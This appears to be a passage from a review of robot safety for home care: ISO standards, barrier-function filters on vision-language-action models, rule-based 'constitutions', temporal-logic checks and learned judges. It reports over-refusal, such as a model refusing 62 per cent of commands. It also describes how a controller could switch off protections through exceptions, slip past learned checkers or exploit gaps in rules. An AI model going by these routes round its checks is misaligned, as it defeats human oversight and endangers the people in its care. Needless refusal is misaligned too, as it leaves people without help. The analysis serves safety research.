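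ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 2 now includes speed and separation monitoring, with the formulas in a normative annex, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains. A company must follow a normative annex to claim that it meets the standard. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, which covers the placement of safety equipment. That standard uses 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026).

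A factory can apply the idea with fairly simple equipment. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors two zones around a robot. The robot runs at full speed while both are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone, and stops when the person enters the inner one. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) turns the separation rule into a barrier function by predicting how close the person and robot will get before the robot stops.

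A home-care robot can't keep its distance from a woman it is lifting. For contact, engineers use power and force limiting, which allows the robot to touch someone as long as the energy of the impact stays below a threshold. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives a speed limit from the maximum force F_max for a part of the body, its stiffness k, and the masses of the robot and the body part. If μ is the effective mass of the two together, the energy of the impact must satisfy

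½μv² ≤ F_max²/2k, so v ≤ F_max/√(kμ).

With an illustrative force limit of 100 N, stiffness of 25,000 N/m and mass of 1.7 kg, the robot may make contact at up to about 0.49 m/s. This speed limit protects against a bump but not a slow squeeze, so the robot's grip needs a separate force limit.

Neither part of ISO 10218 was written for robots in the home. Part 1 excludes service robots and household products (ISO, 2025), and part 2 does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). The maker of a home-care robot would turn to ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. The physics is the same in a home as in a factory, but a factory can train its workers and fence off the robot.

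### Why the controller's ability does not matter

The proof that a robot stays in its safe set does not depend on how the controller computes its commands. The controller could be a few lines of code or a system that plans better than any person, and the filter would still output only commands that satisfy the same inequality. People can therefore limit a robot's motion without understanding why the controller issued a given command, which makes the method attractive when the controller is more capable than the people overseeing it.

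The argument holds only if the model of the robot and its surroundings is correct, the filter has final control over the motors, and engineers can define the hazard as a physical state.

### Results for learned controllers

Researchers have recently tested filters on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements. These models learn from demonstrations and are not guaranteed to avoid hazards.

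*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. A second AI model identifies the object most likely to be in the robot's way, and other software locates it. The filter then encloses the object and the robot's gripper in virtual ellipsoids and keeps the two apart. In 1,600 simulated trials with household objects, the share without a collision rose from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. The robot also completed more of its tasks, because it knocked over fewer objects that then got in its way.

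In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) extended the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracked the hazard as it moved. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) protected the whole arm and anything it was holding. They computed h from a map of the free space around the robot by solving an equation whose solution is zero on every obstacle and positive in the free space between them. The resulting function is shaped like a sheet pinned down along the obstacles and inflated from below.

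| Filter | What it protects | Collision-free trials, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gripper | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Agarwal | Gripper, wrist and forearm | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

All three used π0.5 in simulation, but the rows are not directly comparable because the tests count collisions differently and Agarwal's figures are averages over six conditions, five of them with a moving hazard. The first result has some independent support. Agarwal, and separately Wilkinson and colleagues, ran AEGIS on their own versions of the original test, and it avoided collisions in about 69 and 73 per cent of trials respectively.

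A safety filter can reduce collisions and still leave a robot unable to finish its task. With Wilkinson and colleagues' filter, there were about a third as many collisions as with AEGIS, but the share of tasks completed without a collision was similar, at 52.1 and 54.4 per cent respectively. In Agarwal's tests with a stationary hazard, the share of trials in which the robot avoided the hazard but failed its task rose from 1.5 per cent with no filter to 21.9 per cent with a filter covering the gripper, wrist and forearm. A filter can make a robot get stuck, for example when the goal is directly behind an obstacle and the allowed command closest to the intended one is to stay put. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted stopping points. The woman at home is better off with a late supper than a burn, but a robot that often gets stuck is of little use to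 her.

There is less evidence from real robots. Agarwal used a physical arm for tasks such as putting a sugar cube in a cup. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 of the placements with the filter and 13 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues had an arm put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm avoided both in the trials they describe, but they give no success rate.

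The hazards in these tests also move slowly. Agarwal's simulated hazards travel at 5 cm/s, while the daughter in the hallway walks at 1.6 m/s. His system updates the hazard's position every quarter of a second, and she would cover 40 cm between updates. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses obstacles slower than the robot's arm so that a competent filter should avoid them. The results are good evidence that filters protect bottles and boxes on a table, but weak evidence that they would protect people walking around a house.

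### When the model is wrong

A correct filter should prevent every collision it covers, but some collisions still occurred. Hu and colleagues' proof assumes that the software has recognised the obstacle, located it and enclosed all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute most failures to mistakes in these steps, and some to parts of the arm that the filter did not protect. In 6 of Agarwal's 624 trials in one condition, the naming model produced a plausible but wrong phrase, and the filter protected a different object.

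Better perception would solve only part of the problem. In the same condition, Agarwal gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion, and the collision rate fell only from 22.4 to 18.4 per cent. The filter still left the elbow and upper arm unprotected, and it relied on an approximate prediction of how the arm's links would move. His test is strict because it counts any trial in which the hazard shifts by more than a millimetre. If only trials with recorded contact are counted, the average rate across all six conditions was 13.2 per cent with the filter and 53.9 per cent without it.

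A model can also become wrong as a robot ages or its load changes. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) considers a robot whose braking falls to 1.2 m/s², whose reaction time grows by 0.06 seconds, and whose sensors need another 10 cm of allowance. With the speeds and braking of the hallway example, these changes increase the separation distance at which the filter must act from 2.07 m to 3.03 m. A robot that still used the old figure would start braking 0.96 m too late.

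Engineers can allow for errors whose size they can bound. For example, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional safety standards require worst-case processing times. For barrier functions, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a set somewhat larger than the original. Designers can then set the original limit further from the danger. This works for worn brakes or a noisy sensor, but a wider margin around the objects a robot has recognised won't keep it from hitting a glass door it has failed to recognise.

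A more capable controller doesn't weaken the proof, but it may take the robot into situations that the model's designers never considered. For example, it might save time by moving a lamp out of its way, which would leave too little light for the cameras that the filter depends on.

### Keeping the last word

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) allows for failures in the software that carries out tasks, as long as that software can't bypass the safety mechanism. It also assumes that the robot still has enough information, time and control to do something safe.

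If the daughter steps out of a doorway 1 m in front of the moving robot, its motors can't stop it in time. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which no command satisfies both a robot's motor limits and its safety constraints. For systems with linear equations, it gives tests that identify regions where the safety filter can always find a command that satisfies both. Outside such a region, the robot needs a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible.

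Agarwal's system has no such fallback. When no command satisfies the constraints, the robot carries out the controller's original command, so the filter no longer restricts the robot when it may be needed most. Agarwal acknowledges this and presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

Exceptions are another way round a filter. Wilkinson and colleagues remove the banana and the bowl from the map of obstacles so that the arm can pick up the banana, because a robot that avoids every object can't pick anything up. Their system identifies these targets from the task description, and they suggest that an AI model could choose them instead. In home care, the target is often the woman. If the controller can decide what counts as a target, it can switch off her protection without breaking a rule. The filter has final control over the robot's motion only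 if something outside the controller decides which exceptions to allow.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Stopping is usually a good fallback for a robot on a wide wheeled base. But a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. Mint reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and a safety engineer warned that one "can fall over and crush you".

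The separation distance therefore has to cover the fall as well. Suppose a humanoid 1.7 m tall brakes as well as the robot in the hallway but might then topple forwards. If the margin has to equal its height, the distance rises from 2.07 m to 3.27 m. This figure assumes a known stopping time, but according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, that time depends on the balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride. Engineers can only go by the longest stopping time they observe. The paper does not claim that the complete robot is certified.

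Walking robots weaken the main argument for filters, which is that their safety guarantee does not rely on the controller. A wheeled robot's brakes work however badly its controller behaves, but a walking robot can stop safely only if its balancing software, which is part of the controller, keeps working.

Makers are trying to reduce the danger of falls through design. The German company Neura Robotics says that if its 80 kg humanoid can't recover its balance, it will collapse onto itself like a demolished building. The San Francisco Bay Area company Dexmate puts its robots on wheels, with the battery in the base. For home care, wheels look like the better choice unless the robot has to climb stairs.

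Most robot standards assume that a machine is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, according to a report on humanoids by the engineering association IEEE (2025). A proposal for a new standard, from the British standards body BSI, describes gaps between the existing ones. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

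ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill these gaps. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs, wheels or both. According to the standards director of the US trade association A3, quoted by ZDNet Korea, the project received formal approval in May 2025 and has a 36-month schedule, with publication expected around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. By mid-2026 the project had reached the committee-draft stage, in which ISO's members comment on a first full text.

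The new ISO standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. It leaves household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. A second part will cover how companies install the workplace robots at particular sites. If a company sells a two-legged care robot before 2028, its engineers will have to work out for themselves what counts as a safe stop.

### Hazards that are hard to write as physical states

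Engineers have made so much progress on physical safety because they can define it as avoiding a set of physical states, as Sinha and colleagues explain. Some physical hazards are hard to include in that set. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot's arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still pull it off the table. Engineers could add the cord to the state the robot tracks, but only if they thought of it and the robot could see it.

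The limits on a robot's motion can also depend on what happened earlier. In another of their examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, someone asks it to wipe a pale chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't tell by looking whether there is still paint on it. The robot has to remember that it never finished rinsing the cloth, even though its task has changed.

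One response is to have the robot learn the limit. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a real arm handling an open bag that could spill, a hazard that is difficult to express in equations. A neural network learned to predict from camera images how close the robot was to a spill, and the filter used this prediction as h. In one test, the arm spilled the bag every time when it ran without the filter. But the proof now applies to the limit the network learned, and people can find out only by testing whether that limit matches the real one.

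Other hazards depend on what an action means to the people involved. Neither the force limiter on the robot's wrist nor a filter can detect whether the woman has agreed to be lifted. The filter could include her answer as another variable, but another part of the robot would first have to interpret what she said.

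## Written rules for hazards that depend on meaning

A robot can serve peanuts to someone who is allergic to them without making any unsafe movement. Sinha and colleagues use this as an example of semantic safety, which depends on what things mean and what people use them for. Their other examples include handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, leaving a blanket on a space heater, and turning off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance. Developers have tried to prevent such mistakes with written rules, which an AI model or a logic program applies to the robot's plans.

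### Why geometry is not enough

A barrier function h(x) has one value for each physical state x. Suppose the home-care robot brings the woman a bowl of raisins one day and a bowl of peanuts the next. If the bowls weigh the same and follow the same path, x is the same both times, so a limit based on h can't permit the raisins and forbid the peanuts. Engineers could add the contents of the bowl to x, then her allergies, then the age of a visiting grandchild. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every such constraint, and extremely hard to define a state that covers both the physical layout of a scene and its meaning.

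The harm also tends to come later. A robot arm that hits someone hurts them at once, but a blanket may lie on a heater for an hour before it catches fire. A robot can mix bleach and ammonia without spilling any, and the dangerous gas forms afterwards. Sinha and colleagues therefore place physical and semantic safety on a spectrum, where a constraint is more semantic if it depends more on context and if more time passes between the mistake and the harm.

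A one-sentence rule can cover many of these cases. For example, "Never serve people food they are allergic to" applies to peanuts, shellfish and dishes nobody has cooked yet. But some part of the robot has to work out how the rule applies to the bowl of food it is holding.

### Asimov's laws and AutoRT

Isaac Asimov set out the best-known rules for robots in his 1942 short story "Runaround". A robot must not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first rule, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

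In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch a vital supply from a place that is dangerous for robots. They give the order casually, so the second law, which requires obedience, applies only weakly. Speedy was expensive, so its makers strengthened the third law, which requires it to protect itself. At a certain distance from the danger, the two laws balance, and Speedy runs in circles there until one of the men puts himself in danger and triggers the first law, which requires robots to protect humans. The laws have a strict order of priority, but it doesn't settle this case because Speedy also weighs how strongly each law applies.

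*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict within Asimov's first law. A robot surgeon that may never injure a human being might refuse to perform a life-saving operation.

For decades nobody had to resolve these conflicts in a real robot. Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed the idea of building in Asimov's laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models removed that obstacle. In 2024, Ahn and colleagues described AutoRT, a system for directing many robots. Its language model criticised its own plans using a robot constitution, a handwritten list of rules in ordinary language, some about safety and others about the robot's body. Sermanet and colleagues thought a handwritten list would miss too many rare hazards.

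### Generating hazards and rules

Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, used AI models to imagine hazards and write rules against them. They called the resulting collection of test questions ASIMOV. The part with pictures comes from a five-step process:

1. The researchers take a frame from a video of everyday tasks in a home or office, filmed by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
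2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that handles text and images, suggests adding something that could make the scene dangerous, such as a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator edits the picture.
3. Gemini writes several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the dining table.
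4. In the same step, Gemini writes rules that would prevent the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. People vote on whether each instruction is undesirable, and their votes settle the correct answer.

Gemini generated one set of text questions from 2023 injury reports collected by about 100 American hospitals. The questions are about how each injury might have happened, such as whether a man slicing carrots on a mandoline should forget to use the guard. Another set contains moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. The whole collection has almost 3 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them.

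A model can often answer the picture questions without looking at the picture, because some actions, such as swinging a chainsaw around, are a bad idea in almost any room. The researchers therefore added 59 scenes of their own with instructions such as "Place finger under this", where the answer depends on whether "this" is a tap or a knife.

A program builds a constitution from thousands of generated rules by checking them one at a time, adding a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict. A language model can then generate a case in which a rule gives a bad result, amend the rule to deal with it, and repeat the process until it finds no more such cases. For the robot surgeon, the amended version of Asimov's first law requires the robot to minimise harm instead of never causing any.

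### How well the constitutions worked

The alignment rate is the share of instructions on which the model's verdict matches the human label. The model classifies each instruction by whether it violates the constitution or, if no constitution is provided, by whether it is undesirable.

For their main comparison, Sermanet and colleagues ran the benchmark in two modes. In the second, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to apply its constitution strictly. Any remaining agreement with people should then come from the constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

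| Rules given to the model | Normal mode | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from the AI company Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

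The paper's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is an average over both modes. In normal mode, the best constitution scored only 4.1 percentage points higher than having no rules and 2.6 higher than Asimov's laws. With 1,140 labels, chance alone could move a score near 85 per cent by about two points either way, and the researchers picked the best constitution from 339. They also note that the model without rules was at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question.

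The constitutions made a bigger difference when the model's values were reversed, and detailed ones helped most. A model can tell whether a robot has left a fenced area without any view about good and evil. A short constitution that relied on the model to know what a good person would do scored 88.8 per cent in normal mode, higher than the winner, but only 61.3 per cent with values reversed.

The same rules can also affect two models differently. In normal mode on the questions about injuries, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6 to 92.0. A short generated constitution raised Gemini's score to 94.7 per cent, but people had labelled only 163 of these questions, so the gain of five points comes to about eight answers.

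An alignment rate is also a poor guide to how often a check approves harmful actions. Suppose the home-care robot receives 1,000 instructions, 100 of them harmful, and its model judges 87.7 per cent correctly. The rate would be the same whether all 123 mistakes were refusals of harmless requests, which would inconvenience the woman, or the model approved all 100 harmful instructions and refused 23 harmless ones.

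Gemini also wrote the test questions and many of the rules, and it answered the questions. The human labels provide an outside check on its answers, but not on whether its questions cover the hazards of a real home. If Gemini never describes a certain kind of accident, that accident will be missing from both the rules and the test.

### From Gemini Robotics 1.5 to Gemini Robotics 2

In September 2025, Google DeepMind launched two models that work together to control a robot (Google DeepMind, 2025). Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") plans the task and gives instructions in ordinary language. Gemini Robotics 1.5 turns each instruction into movement. The instructions are an obvious place to apply written rules, because a checker can read each one before the robot moves.

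A second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models recognise the risk of injury, follow the limits of a particular robot body, and detect danger developing in a video. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, the leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all had violation rates of at least 30 per cent when they had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together.

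Google launched Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026 with a new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report large gains on two safety tests. One measures whether a model follows physical constraints while it reasons, and the other whether it detects people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a post on a software vendor's blog, gives the figures from Google's charts:

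| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people (1 m test) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 came out in April 2026, so Google's planner improved greatly in less than four months. Two general-purpose models did far better than ER 1.6, even though Google had built ER 1.6 for robots. But 97.9 per cent accuracy is still low for a safety limit. If the home-care robot faced 50 such decisions a day, each as hard as those in the test, it would get about one a day wrong.

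The launch also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for planners that direct other software. A planner acts through "tool calls", which are requests to another program, such as the model that moves the arm. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu add that the planner has to monitor its surroundings.

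In the woman's home, a safe planner would refuse to dry a towel on the heater. It would recognise that it can't lift a wardrobe, and if she asked for "the white pills" when there were two bottles of them, it would ask which she meant. Neither launch post gives a score for ASIMOV-Agentic, and both refer readers to a separate technical report on safety.

The score will be hard to interpret without the number of unnecessary refusals and questions, because a planner could avoid approving a dangerous tool call by refusing them all, and avoid missing a case where it should ask for help by always asking. *ARC* objects that the benchmark tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify the complete robot or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, a planner might score well without knowing that this woman can't eat peanuts.

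Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the document describing the planner's intended uses, forbids safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare. That would rule out lifting the woman or bringing her medicine. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work only when the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

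### Refusals in independent tests

A language model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may still carry it out when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares the two settings using five unsafe tasks, including putting a screwdriver into a toaster and a can of compressed air on a burner. Seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, received the tasks as text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The paper concludes that refusal does not carry over from chat to robot control.

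*Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six of these models on four of the tasks. Four of the six refused in most trials when told to stab a baby doll. This is encouraging, since the models had no separate safety check, but a limit has to hold every time, and few household hazards are as easy to recognise as stabbing a doll.

Models can do much better when their rules suit a specific job. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models that direct humanoid robots working with people. In simulation, Claude and Gemini broke no safety rules in 500 turns under each condition. The older GPT-4o-mini had 34 violations in one condition and 29 in another, and a small model run locally had 180 and 65.

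Zero violations in 500 turns is good evidence, but if the turns are independent, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a robot that takes 200 instructions a day would break a rule about once a day. A larger local model also reached zero violations, but it did so by refusing 62 per cent of all commands, so the woman would have to do most things herself or wait for her daughter.

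### Turning rules into temporal logic

Developers can instead translate a rule into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. A program can then check the formula without having to interpret an English sentence. The letter G means "always", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". These are two rules for the home-care robot:

- **Cleaning:** G ¬(bleach ∧ ammonia), where the two terms mean that each chemical is in the bucket. The bucket must never contain both.
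- **Lifting:** G(lift → brakes). Whenever the robot is lifting her into the wheelchair, its brakes must be on.

Temporal logic is especially useful when a limit depends on what happened earlier, as with the robot that has to remember it never finished rinsing paint out of a cloth. The rule might be:

G(paint → (¬wipe W rinsed)).

Here "paint" is true when the robot has just finished wiping up paint, and W means "unless and until". After using the cloth on paint, the robot may not wipe anything else with it until it has finished rinsing the cloth. A program can enforce this by recording whether the cloth is clean or dirty. Wiping up paint changes the record to "dirty", and only a completed rinse changes it back. If someone interrupts the rinse, the record stays "dirty", and the program blocks the next command to wipe a chair.

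A program can enforce some rules only if they include a deadline. The rule "the robot will eventually take the pan off the heat" hasn't been broken however long the pan has been burning, because the robot might still remove it later. Adding "within 20 minutes" lets the program detect when the rule has been broken. To prevent that, the program also has to make the robot start early enough to reach the stove in time.

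*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes two systems that check actions before a robot carries them out. Safety Chip compares proposed actions with temporal rules, blocks those that break a rule, and prompts the planner to try again. RoboSafe generates safety checks and applies them to the proposed action and the robot's recent history. RoboSafe can adapt to new situations more easily than Safety Chip, but someone has to judge whether the generated checks are right.

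Researchers also use formal conditions to test robots. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes IS-Bench, a simulated benchmark with 161 scenarios and 388 safety risks. It checks some conditions just before each action and others at the end of the task. In one scenario, a robot has to clean a sink with an electric blender in it. Wiping the sink straight away breaks a condition, but the robot can wipe it safely after moving the blender to the counter. A check made only at the end might miss the danger because the sink would already be clean.

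### Task success and safe success

A robot can complete a task but break a safety rule while doing so. Suppose it brings the woman her soup in 80 of 100 trials, but in 15 of those it carries the hot bowl over her lap. Its success rate is 80 per cent, and its rate of safe success is 65 per cent. The 15-point gap is the share of trials that were unsafe but would be counted as successes if nobody measured safety.

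*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) addresses this gap for vision-language-action models. It leaves the tasks of existing benchmarks unchanged and adds a separate safety score. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) instead makes safety part of the definition of success. This gives a single number for safe performance, but that number is harder to compare with success rates from the original tasks.

The safety score in *SafeVLA-Bench* uses signal temporal logic, which applies to quantities that vary over time, such as distance. Suppose the bowl must stay at least 0.5 m from the woman until the robot puts it down. If d(t) is the distance at time t, the score for a trial is

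ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 0.5 m).

A positive score means the robot always kept its distance, and a negative one shows how far it went past the limit at the worst moment. Other benchmarks add up the violation over the whole trial, which can change the ranking. If the bowl comes 20 cm too close for a tenth of a second, the total is 0.02 metre-seconds. If it stays 1 cm too close for ten seconds, the total is 0.1. The second trial is five times worse by the total, but the first is 20 times worse by the worst-moment score. The worst moment is probably the better guide for hot soup, though the total may matter more for something like heat from a lamp.

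*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers a wider range of hazards, with 66 basic scenarios in 13 categories. Some categories concern the robot's physical actions, and others concern its instructions or what it sees. These categories help developers find where a failure began. For example, a robot that serves peanuts because it misheard the request needs a different fix from one that mistook the peanuts for raisins.

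### Giving a check the power to refuse

Telling a planner the rules is a much weaker safeguard than having another program block commands that break them. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) measured the difference with a language model directing a group of robots. When the model was given a list of the robots' skills, the share of its planned actions that matched a real skill rose from 51 to 96 per cent. Yet it still sent out 23 per cent of the invalid steps, which called for a skill that did not exist or that the robot was not in the right state to use.

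The researchers then kept the same prompt and added a gate that could stop a faulty step from reaching the robots. The model sent out no invalid steps, and the gate blocked all eight faults that the researchers had introduced, without blocking anything by mistake. The test was small, and the paper's confidence interval for the share of faults blocked runs from 68 to 100 per cent. But because both versions used the same prompt, the improvement must have come from the gate's ability to block steps.

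This supports building a semantic check like a safety filter for motion, with final control over what the robot does. Sermanet and colleagues proposed a similar design, in which a separate "safety brain" applies the constitution to every instruction before it reaches the robot's body. They did not build the complete system, and they said that a constitution would be ineffective without a secure system around it.

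### Conflicts and exceptions

Generated rules can conflict, as Asimov's did. One of Sermanet and colleagues' constitutions requires the robot to obtain consent before any action and also to activate emergency systems without hesitation when a situation becomes unsafe. If the woman is unconscious and there is smoke in the room, the robot can't follow both rules. The constitution doesn't specify which one to set aside, though a person would know at once and an AI model may be able to work it out.

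Temporal logic has an advantage here because a program can check the rules for conflicts before anyone uses the robot. If one formula requires consent before every lift and another requires a lift within a minute of a fire alarm, the program can find the conflict that arises when the woman doesn't answer. Someone then has to decide which rule takes priority. The program can find conflicts only among the rules it has, and it can't detect a bad rule that conflicts with none of the others.

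Exceptions are harder, because every amendment can require another. Sermanet and colleagues' 128 generated rules grew from about 12,500 characters to almost 300,000 over ten rounds of amendment, roughly the length of a short novel. A model has to process the full text with each request, which slows the robot down. The researchers also want people to review every constitution carefully, which takes hours at that length and must be repeated after each revision. Most of the additional text achieved little, since a 32-rule constitution based on science fiction came within two points of the highest-scoring constitution's average at about a twenty-fourth of the length.

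More amendments don't always improve a rule. After ten rounds of amendments, Asimov's laws scored 81.5 per cent in normal mode, down from 85.1, and 54.0 per cent with values reversed, down from 65.1. An exception written for one case may also permit actions in other cases that its author never considered. "Minimise harm" allows the surgeon to operate, but a robot could also use it to justify washing the woman by force to prevent sores.

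Other rules make sense only in certain places. One generated rule was to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. A hospital might want this rule, but it would leave the home-care robot stuck in whichever room it started in. Sermanet and colleagues expect each organisation to edit the rules for its own setting and to collect judgements from the people who will live or work with the robot.

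### A learned model as judge

Sermanet and colleagues tested their checker on live video. They gave it a constitution and an instruction to use a knife on whatever was on a chopping board. It allowed the knife when the board held a banana but refused when it held a hand. In another session, it refused to let the user cut a banana because the constitution protected fragile items, and it refused to cut an egg because the constitution forbade harming living things. The researchers consider the banana refusal a failure of common sense, but say people disagree about the egg.

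Temporal logic doesn't remove the need for such judgements. The formula for the bucket is exact, but a program can apply it only after something has identified the liquids as bleach and ammonia. In a home, a learned model usually does this from an image of the bottle. If the model misidentifies the ammonia cleaner as vinegar, the program will apply the formula correctly and still approve the mixture.

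A separate checker can still catch some of a planner's mistakes. Sermanet and colleagues had a checker judge seven dangerous driving commands or situations, each with camera images. It judged five correctly without a constitution or additional prompting, and all seven when prompts made it reason step by step and treat the scene as real, even without a constitution. So the separate check and the prompts may have mattered as much as the rules. But with only seven cases, a checker that fails a third of the time would still get a perfect score about 6 per cent of the time.

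Newer planners can also get past a learned checker. In *LEASH* (2026), AI models check a robot's tasks and actions against a written policy. One planner, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, sometimes failed to follow the policy, and 13 of its unsafe actions passed the action check. The task check also performed clearly worse on a physical robot than in simulation. Hostile instructions can also defeat rules applied by a language model.

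A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the planner proposes something harmful in 2 per cent of cases and the checker misses 10 per cent of harmful proposals. If their mistakes are unrelated, the robot does something harmful in 0.2 per cent of cases. If both models learned from similar data and make the same mistakes, the figure could be close to 2 per cent. Developers can make shared mistakes less likely by taking the most important facts from something other than a learned model. For example, the robot could scan the barcode on a packet of food and compare the ingredients with a list of allergies that the woman's doctor has approved.

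## Whether limits written by people hold for a more capable system

A robot can misread a label or misapply a rule at any level of ability. A robot that is more capable than its overseers poses a further problem, because it may find harmful acts that the people who wrote the rules could not think of and so did not rule out. This can happen even if the robot perceives everything correctly and every check works.

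### What a capability gap adds

Gaps in the rules become more dangerous as a system becomes more capable. A robot vacuum cleaner needs no rule against reading its owner's letters because it can't read. A more capable system can do more things, so its designers are more likely to have missed some when writing the rules. It also searches more thoroughly for ways to achieve its goals, so it is more likely to find the actions they missed. People may not understand the consequences of its plans well enough to stop it.

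### Acts nobody thought of

Designers can check every option in a very small world. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky described, uses noughts and crosses as an example. If designers forbid a program to play in the centre, they can check that no other square works almost as well. Nobody can check every action a robot could take in a household. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents, which are language models that plan and use tools with little supervision. It lists encountering situations that designers did not anticipate among the distinctive risks of agents.

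New abilities make the problem worse. Suppose the home-care robot learns to use the woman's online accounts. It could then order her groceries, but it could also cancel a hospital appointment or write to her friends in her name. The old rules about lifting and bleach would still apply, but they don't cover any of these actions.

How much this matters depends on how the designers wrote the range. If they listed forbidden acts F(s), the range is everything else:

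P(s) = A(s) \ F(s).

Every new act is then permitted until someone forbids it. If they listed allowed acts L(s), the range is

P(s) = A(s) ∩ L(s),

and every new act is forbidden until someone allows it. The Arbital essay recommends allowed lists for this reason. The price is that the robot can't use a helpful new skill, such as phoning the pharmacy, until someone has approved it.

### The nearest act the rules miss

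When people ban a harmful act that a system has performed, the system is likely to choose a very similar act that falls just outside the ban. Yudkowsky calls this second act the "nearest unblocked strategy".

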